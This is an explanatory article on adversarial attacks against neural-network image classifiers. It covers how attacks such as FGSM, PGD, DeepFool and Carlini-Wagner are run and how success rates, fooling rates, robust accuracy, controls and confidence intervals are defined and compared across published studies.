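# Measuring adversarial attacks on image classifiers by misclassification rate and loss of confidence

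## Image classifiers, confidence scores and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial attack alters the picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in neural networks in 2013. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the network VGG-19 labelled a photograph of a robin correctly with 98.23% confidence, then mislabelled it after an attack changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

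Researchers usually report how many more images the classifier gets wrong after an adversarial attack than before, and how far its confidence in the right class has fallen or moved to a wrong one. Both measurements depend on what the attacker may change, what they know and which procedure they run.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Most work on attacks rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1. From the list $x$ the classifier computes one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. Logits have no fixed scale, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

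$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The exponential preserves order, so the softmax never changes the predicted label. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Standard software uses this property to prevent overflow by subtracting the largest logit first. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that the exponential of any logit above about 88 overflows in 32-bit arithmetic.

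Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, fox, dog) receives a photograph of a cat and computes the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The softmax probability of a class is the classifier's confidence in that class. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 84% of the time when its confidence is 84%. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee calibration, which has to be checked separately.

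Two confidences matter for measuring attacks, top confidence, which is the model's confidence in the predicted class, and true-class confidence, which is its confidence in the correct class. On the cat photograph both are 84.4%, since the prediction is correct. If an attack changes the logits to 1, 6 and 0, the label becomes "fox", top confidence rises to 99.1%, and true-class confidence falls to 0.7%. Anyone who tracked only top confidence would record a rise of about 15 points, even though the attack had succeeded.

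Many attacks work directly on logits, using the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. In the example, the margin is 2 before the attack and −5 after it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses this definition, under which an attack has succeeded exactly when the margin is negative. Terminology varies between papers. Barron and colleagues define "logit margin" as the true class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. Their margin $m$ determines true-class confidence exactly, as $1/(1+e^{-m})$, but it is negative whenever that confidence is below 50%, even if the correct class still has the highest confidence. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call the logit itself a "confidence value".

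Attacks also need a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of true-class confidence. It is 0.17 for the original cat photograph and 5.0 for the attacked one.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let $y$ be the true class of the image $x$. In notation close to that of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ when

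$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

The first condition requires the predicted label to be wrong. The second keeps the altered image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the third keeps all $d$ of its colour values in the valid range.

Definitions of an adversarial image differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original correctly, and this determines which images belong in the denominator of a success rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, require a correct original label. Without that requirement, an image that was misclassified from the start counts as adversarial with no change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attack free to pick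 the easiest wrong class needs no change on 20% of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define a perturbation as adversarial when it changes whatever label the classifier first gave. Under this definition, an attack on an initially misclassified image could succeed by producing the correct label.

### The size of a change

The subscript $p$ indicates which norm is used to express the size of a change as one number. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

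L∞ budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because an ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, each value can change by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the norm. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. Shifting all 3,072 values of one of its images by 8/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.031, an L0 size of 1,024 pixels and an L2 size of 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an L∞ size of 1, an L0 size of 1 pixel and an L2 size of 1.73. The two changes are almost equal in L2, but the single-pixel change is 32 times as large in L∞ and about a thousandth of the size in L0. Carlini and Wagner hold that no such norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

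*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why small changes to the input values can be enough, starting with linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If all $n$ values move by $\varepsilon$, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in output therefore grows with $n$, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 moves the output by about 96 times the average weight size. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

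A stated $\varepsilon$ means little without its scale. In the ImageNet demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ was one step in the pixel values of an 8-bit image, converted to their network's numerical range. On a 0-to-1 scale, one step is 0.0039. Attacks compute fractional pixel values, but saved images store whole numbers, so rounding can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted successes only after rounding.

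The most common budget for small images is 8/255. Cinà and colleagues cite it as an example of a preset budget, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For larger images, Wang and colleagues follow a common practice of allowing 16/255.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The two can overlap in practice. Scionis and colleagues sometimes aim an attack at a chosen class only to guide the search, and accept any misclassification that results.

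In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

A query-based attack does not use the gradient. The attacker submits images and reads either the scores (a score-based attack) or just the label (a decision-based attack). *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes one query-based attack, Sparse-RS, which swaps randomly chosen pixels into the set it alters, gives them random extreme values, and keeps the result only if a loss such as the logit margin goes down.

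A transfer attack builds its adversarial images without querying the target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who builds the images on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can fully access, and then submits them to the target. The misclassification rate and confidence worth reporting are the target's.

### Attacks that raise the loss within a budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

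$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ its gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. The method takes little compute, but it is crude when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner ran a targeted version on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and allowed any $\varepsilon$. The attack always produced the easiest wrong digit, produced a randomly chosen one for 42% of images and never produced the hardest.

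Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attack increases the loss, and "descent" refers to the loss with its sign reversed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from random points inside the budget to avoid depending on one path. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses.

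Repeating the gradient step makes a white-box attack much more effective. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 at 16/255, it mislabelled 49.2% of the FGSM images and 99.6% of those from iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start. But when they showed the same images to another network, VGG-16, it mislabelled 54.6% of the FGSM images and only 36.5% of the iterated ones. The extra steps plausibly exploit quirks of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 does not share.

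Any single attack can miss an adversarial example, so evaluators often combine several. They usually use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the public ranking RobustBench relies on.

### Attacks that look for the nearest error

Minimum-norm attacks turn the problem round. They have no budget to fill, and search for the smallest change that produces an error.

DeepFool, which works only as an untargeted attack, builds on a case with an exact solution. If a two-class classifier is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and its label is the sign of $f$, then the boundary between the classes is flat and the shortest step to it is $-f(x)\,w / \|w\|_2^2$. For a neural network, which is not linear, DeepFool uses a linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the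 distance to the boundary with each other class and steps to the nearest. Because the search tends to end exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. The resulting perturbation is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest possible. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average size was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for FGSM at the smallest $\varepsilon$ that fooled the network on 90% of images.

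The Carlini-Wagner attack handles a chosen target class $t$. In its L2 form it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term penalises large changes. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target's logit is larger by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack searches for a good value by repeated trial. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the formula, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, so the attack needs far more computation than FGSM, which takes a single step.

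Software libraries call $\kappa$ the "confidence" parameter, but it is a lead in logits, not a probability, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) make clear in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack's objective does not reward going past the boundary, so if two classes hold nearly all the probability, the target ends up at about 50%. At $\kappa = 5$ it would reach 99.3%. A larger $\kappa$ requires a larger perturbation but improves transfer. Carlini and Wagner found that the transfer rate between two MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, rose steadily from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 20$ and then levelled off near 100%.

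### Where an attack stops, and the confidence it leaves

Cinà and colleagues describe the two families as opposite ends of a trade-off in which a more confident error needs a larger perturbation. FGSM and PGD normally use the whole perturbation budget and keep raising the loss after the label has flipped, so true-class confidence keeps falling. DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$, stop just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class barely leads.

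The names for families of attacks depend on which class's confidence an author means. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) classes FGSM and PGD as minimum-confidence attacks because they lower confidence in the true class. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls attacks of this kind maximum-confidence because they look for the misclassification with the highest confidence.

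The cat photograph shows how much the stopping point matters. The logits are invented, in the order cat, fox, dog.

| Image | Logits | Label | Top confidence | True-class confidence | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 1 | cat | 84.4% | 84.4% | 2 |
| Attack stops at the nearest error | 2.5, 2.6, 1 | fox | 47.5% | 42.9% | −0.1 |
| Attack spends a larger budget | 1, 6, 0 | fox | 99.1% | 0.7% | −5 |

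Both attacks add one error to the count, but true-class confidence falls by 41 points in one case and by 84 in the other. Most of that gap comes from the attacker's stopping rule, so average confidence after a DeepFool attack is not comparable with average confidence after a PGD attack as a measure of a classifier's fragility.

An attack's effect on an image includes whether the label changed and how far the scores moved. These two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got fewer wrong, 89.4%, but its average confidence on those errors was 97.6%.

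## Counting misclassifications before and after an attack

An error count needs three labels for each image: the true class, the classifier's prediction for the original, and its prediction for the attacked version. It does not use the classifier's confidence. Researchers combine the three labels into at least six rates, some of which have the same name.

### One attack, eight numbers

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, a classifier labels 900 correctly. An attacker with no access to the classifier uses a surrogate model to alter all 1,000 images and submits them. The classifier now mislabels 540 of the 900 images it originally got right. Of the 100 it originally got wrong, it labels 20 correctly, gives 30 a different wrong label, and gives 50 the same wrong label as before.

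| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | $a$ = 360 | $b$ = 540 | 900 |
| Wrong before | $c$ = 20 | $d$ = 80 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | $N$ = 1,000 |

These four counts and $s$, the number of images that changed from one wrong label to another (here 30), are enough to compute every commonly used rate.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate before the attack | $(c+d)/N$ | 10% |
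| Misclassification rate after the attack | $(b+d)/N$ | 62% |
| Rise in the misclassification rate | $(b-c)/N$ | 52 points |
| Attack success rate (over initially correct images) | $b/(a+b)$ | 60% |
| New errors as a share of all images | $b/N$ | 54% |
| Fooling rate (any change of predicted label) | $(b+c+s)/N$ | 59% |
| Robust accuracy | $a/N$ | 36% |
| Plain accuracy after the attack | $(a+c)/N$ | 38% |

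The misclassification rate rises by 52 points rather than 54 because the 20 accidental corrections offset 20 of the 540 new errors. These corrections also make plain accuracy after the attack 2 points higher than robust accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly both before and after the attack. The two accuracies are equal if the attacker perturbs only images that the classifier initially gets right, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) do in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Then $c$ is zero, the misclassification rate rises by 54 points, and both accuracies are 36%.

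Robust accuracy and attack success rate are tied together by an identity that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state and that follows in one step from the counts:

$$\frac{a}{N} = \frac{a+b}{N}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

In the example, 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. The identity lets a reader convert one paper's success rate into another's robust accuracy, as long as the clean accuracy comes from the same images. Using plain accuracy after the attack in place of robust accuracy would give a success rate of 1 − 0.38/0.90, or 57.8%, instead of the correct 60%.

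Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose the first has a clean accuracy of 90%, and the attack succeeds on 60% of the images it first gets right, leaving a robust accuracy of 36%. The second has a clean accuracy of 60%, and the attack succeeds on 45% of the images it first gets right, leaving a robust accuracy of 33%. The second classifier does better by attack success rate, but the first does better by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is probably the more useful measure for choosing a classifier to deploy, since it counts the correct answers that remain after the attack. Attack success rate is better suited to comparing attacks on one classifier, because clean accuracy is then the same for all of them.

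### The same names for different rates

Written out in full, with $f(x)$ for the predicted label and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i') \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]}$$

Dong, Fu and colleagues use this formula for untargeted attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still use it in 2026. They restrict the denominator so that the classifier's ordinary mistakes don't count toward the attack's score.

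Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, instead count all images that end up misclassified within the budget and divide by the size of the whole test set. Their "attack success rate" is therefore the misclassification rate after the attack, 62% in the example. It rises to 64% if the evaluator credits the attack with all 100 initial errors because those images need no perturbation. Either way, an attack that does nothing scores 10%. They also say that inconsistent metrics make comparisons across papers unreliable.

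Some definitions don't make clear what to count in the denominator. The survey by Guo and colleagues divides the number of successful adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples. Many authors call an image adversarial only if it fools the classifier, and under that usage the rate is always 100%. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides successful attacks by attempts, but leaves unclear whether altering an already misclassified image counts as an attempt. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) avoids the first problem by calling any image the attack produces a "candidate adversarial image", whether or not it fools the classifier.

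The fooling rate comes from work on universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds unchanged to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as the share of images whose predicted label changes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

The fooling rate does not use the true label $y_i$, so a researcher can compute it on unlabelled photographs. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. One pattern that changed no colour value by more than 10 out of 255 changed the label predicted by the network VGG-F for 93.7% of these images. Another pattern within the same limit changed the label predicted by VGG-19 for 77.8%.

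These percentages differ from error rates because they count every label change, including those that add no error. In the 1,000-image example, 30 of the 590 changes replaced one wrong label with another, and 20 corrected a mistake. The share of such changes can be larger on ImageNet, because more images are misclassified before the attack. Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 78.0% for Inception v3, which means 220 errors per 1,000 images.

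The fooling rate and the misclassification rate use different definitions of an adversarial example. The fooling rate requires the predicted label to change, while the misclassification rate requires it to be wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a third definition, "error region", which requires the label to differ from the true class of the altered image. This distinction matters if the alteration is big enough to change what the picture shows. They argue that the three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. That seems right for a classifier that is 99% accurate, but in the example, where accuracy is 90%, the fooling rate and the misclassification rate after the attack already differ by 3 percentage points.

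The meaning of "fooling rate" has since changed. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks on classifiers of radar images, cite the universal-perturbation work for the term but define it as the share of initially correctly classified images that are misclassified after the attack. They compute it separately for each class of vehicle and average the results, so a class with few images counts as much as a class with many.

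Accuracy after an attack has the same problem. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a model-testing library, uses "robust" for performance on all attacked samples and "adversarial" for performance on those the model classified correctly before the attack. By these definitions, robust accuracy in the example is 38% and adversarial accuracy is 360 out of 900, or 40%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the 36%.

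| Term | Who uses it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Dong and colleagues, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | 60% |
| Attack success rate | Cinà and colleagues | 62% or 64% |
| Fooling rate | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 59% |
| Fooling rate | Lemeire and colleagues (before averaging over classes) | 60% |
| Adversarial accuracy | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | 36% |
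| Adversarial accuracy | HEART | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | HEART | 38% |

HEART suggests judging robustness by subtracting either of its two figures from clean accuracy. Subtracting robust accuracy works and gives the 52 points found earlier. Subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 90 − 40 = 50 points, which is hard to interpret because the 90% refers to all 1,000 images and the 40% only to the 900 classified correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy on those 900 was therefore 100%, so the fall is 60 points.

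### Targeted success

Dong and colleagues restrict the denominator only for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, they divide the number of images classified as their target class by the total number of images, $N$.

Each target is drawn at random from the wrong classes, so an image that the classifier already misclassifies may have been given the target label before the attack. With ten classes there are nine possible targets, and about 11 of the 100 initial errors in the example would count as successes without any attack, which adds about one point to the success rate. With 1,000 classes the effect almost disappears.

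In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put printed posters and stickers on road signs and photographed the signs. They calculated the success rate of targeted attacks using only the positions from which the classifier had recognised the clean sign.

Results from Eykholt and colleagues show that a targeted success rate can leave out more than a quarter of the misclassifications an attack causes. One subtle poster was meant to make a Right Turn sign look like a Stop sign, and did so in 11 of 15 photographs, a success rate of 73.3%. In the other four the classifier chose a different wrong sign, so as an untargeted attack the poster succeeded every time. A sticker on a coffee mug had a targeted success rate of 71.4% and an untargeted one of 100%. They point out that failing to recognise a traffic sign is a safety risk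 whatever the wrong label is, which is a good reason to report both rates.

### How a denominator can reverse a comparison

*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examines DEEPSEC, a published comparison of attacks and defences. Two of the attacks, LLC and ILLC, push an image towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, LLC in one step and ILLC in many. Against a network trained to resist attacks, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, so the cruder attack appeared more than twice as effective.

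The two percentages have different denominators. DEEPSEC generated its attacked images on an undefended network, kept only those that fooled it, and then tested the defended network on them. Of 1,000 LLC images, 134 fooled the undefended network, while all 1,000 ILLC images did. The 39% for LLC is therefore about 52 images, and the 16.3% for ILLC is 163.

Carlini calls the two figures fundamentally incomparable and does not convert them to a common base. Dividing 52 by 1,000 gives 5.2%, which is a lower bound because some of the 866 discarded images might also have fooled the defended network. LLC would match ILLC only if at least 111 of them had done so.

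Selecting images in advance is legitimate when it matches what an attacker would do. Kurakin and colleagues built attacks on one Inception v3 network, tried them on another trained from a different random start, and reported results with and without selection. The transfer rate uses selection. It is the share of images misclassified by the second network among those that the first network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This describes an attacker who tests altered images on their own network and sends only those that fool it. The error rate covers every altered image, and describes an attacker who modifies everything available. The results at a budget of 16/255 were as follows.

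| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate on all attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 56% | 52% |
| Iterated FGSM | 46% | 51% |
| Iterated steps towards the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

FGSM's transfer rate is 10 points higher than its iterated version's, but their error rates are nearly equal. The last row shows why an error rate after an attack means little without the error rate before it. Undefended Inception v3 networks in the same paper misclassify about 22% of clean ImageNet images, so an error rate of 32% after an attack is a rise of only about 10 points.

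### Controls

Any change to an image can cause some errors. To show that an attack exploits a weakness of the classifier, an experimenter needs to compare it with equally large changes that were not calculated by the attacker.

The usual control for digital images is random noise of equal size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled several kinds of perturbation to the same L2 norm, about 4% of the norm of an average image, and added each to the ImageNet validation images. Their universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels that the network CaffeNet assigned, while random noise changed 10%. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered far more than its size. Random noise would need a norm about ten times as large to change the label of a typical image.

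A random-noise control should match the size of the attack's perturbation in the relevant norm. Noise that moves each colour value by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has the same L∞ limit as an FGSM perturbation, but its L2 norm is only about 58% as large ($1/\sqrt{3}$), so the control is too weak. A fairer control moves every value by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down at random. Kurakin and colleagues constructed such noise to resemble FGSM, but they used it for training.

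A control can also match the attack in more than size. Lemeire and colleagues simulated placing four metal reflectors on and around a vehicle, where they appear as bright spots in a radar image. With optimised positions and angles, the average fooling rate was 69.1%. Bright spots alone hardly confused the classifier, as the rate was 7.4% with random positions and angles, even though the reflectors still faced four directions a quarter-turn apart so that one was always visible.

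Attacks in the physical world need another control, because printing and photographing an image can itself cause errors. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and attacked images side by side on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and ran the classifier on them. They let lighting and camera angle vary, as they would in ordinary photographs. If the software could not find the markers in the corners of a sheet, they discarded the whole photograph. Since each sheet held both clean and attacked versions, the discards should not favour either.

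Accuracy in one of their experiments, with iterated FGSM at 4/255 on 102 randomly chosen images, was:

| | Clean | Attacked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital files | 74.5% | 12.7% | 61.8 points |
| Photographs of printouts | 63.7% | 48.0% | 15.7 points |

Accuracy is 26.5 points lower on the attacked photographs than on the clean files. Printing and photographing the clean images accounts for 10.8 of those points, and the attack accounts for the remaining 15.7.

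The same experiment gives a "destruction rate", the share of images misclassified because of the attack that were classified correctly again once printed and photographed. This rate was 52.4% for the attack in the table, 12.5% for one-step FGSM at 16/255, and 90.3% for the iterated least-likely-class attack at 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

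They also repeated the test on images selected in advance, where the classifier had labelled the original correctly and the attacked file wrongly with at least 80% confidence. This selection favoured the attacker for FGSM at 16/255, where accuracy on the attacked photographs was 5.1%, against 36.4% for random images. But for the iterated least-likely-class attack at the same budget, accuracy rose from 60.0% for random images to 87.5% for the selected ones. High confidence in the wrong label for the digital file did not reliably predict whether the error would persist once the image was photographed.

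All these figures are top-1, meaning that a prediction is correct only if the true class is ranked first. The top-5 rule accepts the true class anywhere among the five highest. Using it raises accuracy on the random FGSM photographs from 36.4% to 67.7%, and so lowers the misclassification rate from about two-thirds to about one-third.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of up to 16/255, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attacks computed their loss from predictions on the photographed printouts, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. A low success rate after printing is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is safe, because it may only mean that the attack was not designed to account for printing.

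Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier correctly identified the clean sign from the same distance and angle. They photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier recognised the clean signs every time, so distance and angle do not explain the errors on altered signs. They also filmed clean and altered signs from a moving car. Black and white stickers made the classifier read a Stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled video frames, while it made no errors on the frames of a clean sign.

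*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an equivalent check for solid objects. The classifier recognised a 3D-printed turtle and baseball in every sample when they had no adversarial textures.

### Label leaking, when attacked images are easier

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network partly on FGSM images, a defence known as adversarial training. When they tested it with FGSM, its accuracy rose, which should never happen under attack. Accuracy was 76.6% on clean images. On attacked images it was 86.2% at a budget of 2/255, 88.7% at 8/255 and 87.0% at 16/255.

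"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" describes an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a single step, which changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The paper counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies one made from the same original without it.

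Two comparisons support this explanation. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with single steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label, accuracy fell from 77.3% on clean images to between 72.0% and 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues recommend against testing robustness with one-step methods that use the true label, and suggest using the classifier's predicted label instead.

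That substitution may not be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even when the attack never received the true labels. It treats the effect as a natural result of training on one-step images, which reshapes the loss around each image so that a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. One result in Kurakin and colleagues fits this explanation. A network trained on single steps towards random classes, which reveal no true label, had an accuracy of 76.4% on clean images and 76.5% under FGSM at 8/255. If this explanation is correct, evaluators need an iterated attack, not just a different label.

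Whether readers notice the problem depends on which rate is reported. At 8/255, the leaking network's misclassification rate fell by 12.1 points, from 23.4% to 11.3%, an obvious sign of trouble. In the notation of the 1,000-image example, $c$ exceeded $b$ by 12.1% of all images, so at least half of the initially misclassified images were classified correctly after the attack. The attack success rate and robust accuracy both ignore $c$, so the first cannot be negative and the second cannot exceed clean accuracy. A paper that reported only those two would appear to show a weak attack or a robust network, and readers would have no sign that the test was broken.

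Plain accuracy can mask small label leaks. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST network from the original FGSM work and found that it leaked no more than 79 labels out of 10,000. Ordinary adversarial errors outnumbered these leaks for most perturbation budgets, so the total error rate still rose and nobody had noticed the leaks.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another 1,000 images would give slightly different rates. For a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

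$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For the attack success rate in the example, $\hat p$ is 0.60 and $n$ is 900, the number of initially correct images. The interval is 60% ± 3.2 points, or roughly 57% to 63%. Success rates of 60% and 61% on a test set of this size are therefore too close to distinguish two attacks on those figures alone. The width of the interval is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it requires four times as many images.

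Kurakin and colleagues computed confidence intervals for error rates on 50,000 images, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points, and marked which training methods were statistically tied for best. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, which gives margins of up to 3 points. In the printing experiment, about 100 images per condition give a margin of nearly 10 points around an accuracy of 48%.

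The formula is unreliable with very few images. Eykholt and colleagues report a success rate of 15 out of 15 for some signs, and for that result the formula gives a margin of error of zero. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from 78% to 100%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 15 photographs as independent when they all show the same sign with the same stickers. Frames from one video aren't independent either.

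The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. It leaves out variation between runs of a randomized attack and does not correct for a weak or faulty attack.

Comparing error rates before and after an attack takes a different calculation, because both come from the same images. The textbook test for two independent samples would treat the 10% and the 62% as if they came from two separate sets of 1,000. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses the pairing. It ignores the images whose status did not change, $a$ and $d$, and asks whether the changes went more often in one direction than the other. If the attack made no difference to accuracy, each change would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

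$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For the example it is $520^2/560$, or about 483, so there is no doubt that the attack did harm. No one needs a test to see that.

Pairing matters when the effect is small, as it often is in a noise control. Suppose random noise, added to the same 1,000 images, turns 14 right labels wrong and 3 wrong labels right, raising the misclassification rate from 10.0% to 11.1%. Treating the results as two independent samples gives a rise of 1.1 ± 2.7 points, which is compatible with no effect. McNemar's statistic, which uses the pairing, is $11^2/17$, or 7.1. An exact coin-toss calculation, preferable for counts this small, gives a probability of about 1.3% for a split of the 17 changes at least this uneven, so the noise does cause errors, though few of them.

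A before-and-after test reveals little about an attack aimed only at images that were initially classified correctly. The count $c$ is zero by design, so the error rate can only go up, and even noise would give a significant result with enough images. It is more informative to pair the attack with a noise control and count the images that only the attack turned into errors and those that only the noise did. The same method can compare two attacks on one classifier, or two classifiers on one test set, provided that the researchers keep the result for every image and not just the totals.

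## How the perturbation budget and the strength of the attack set the rate

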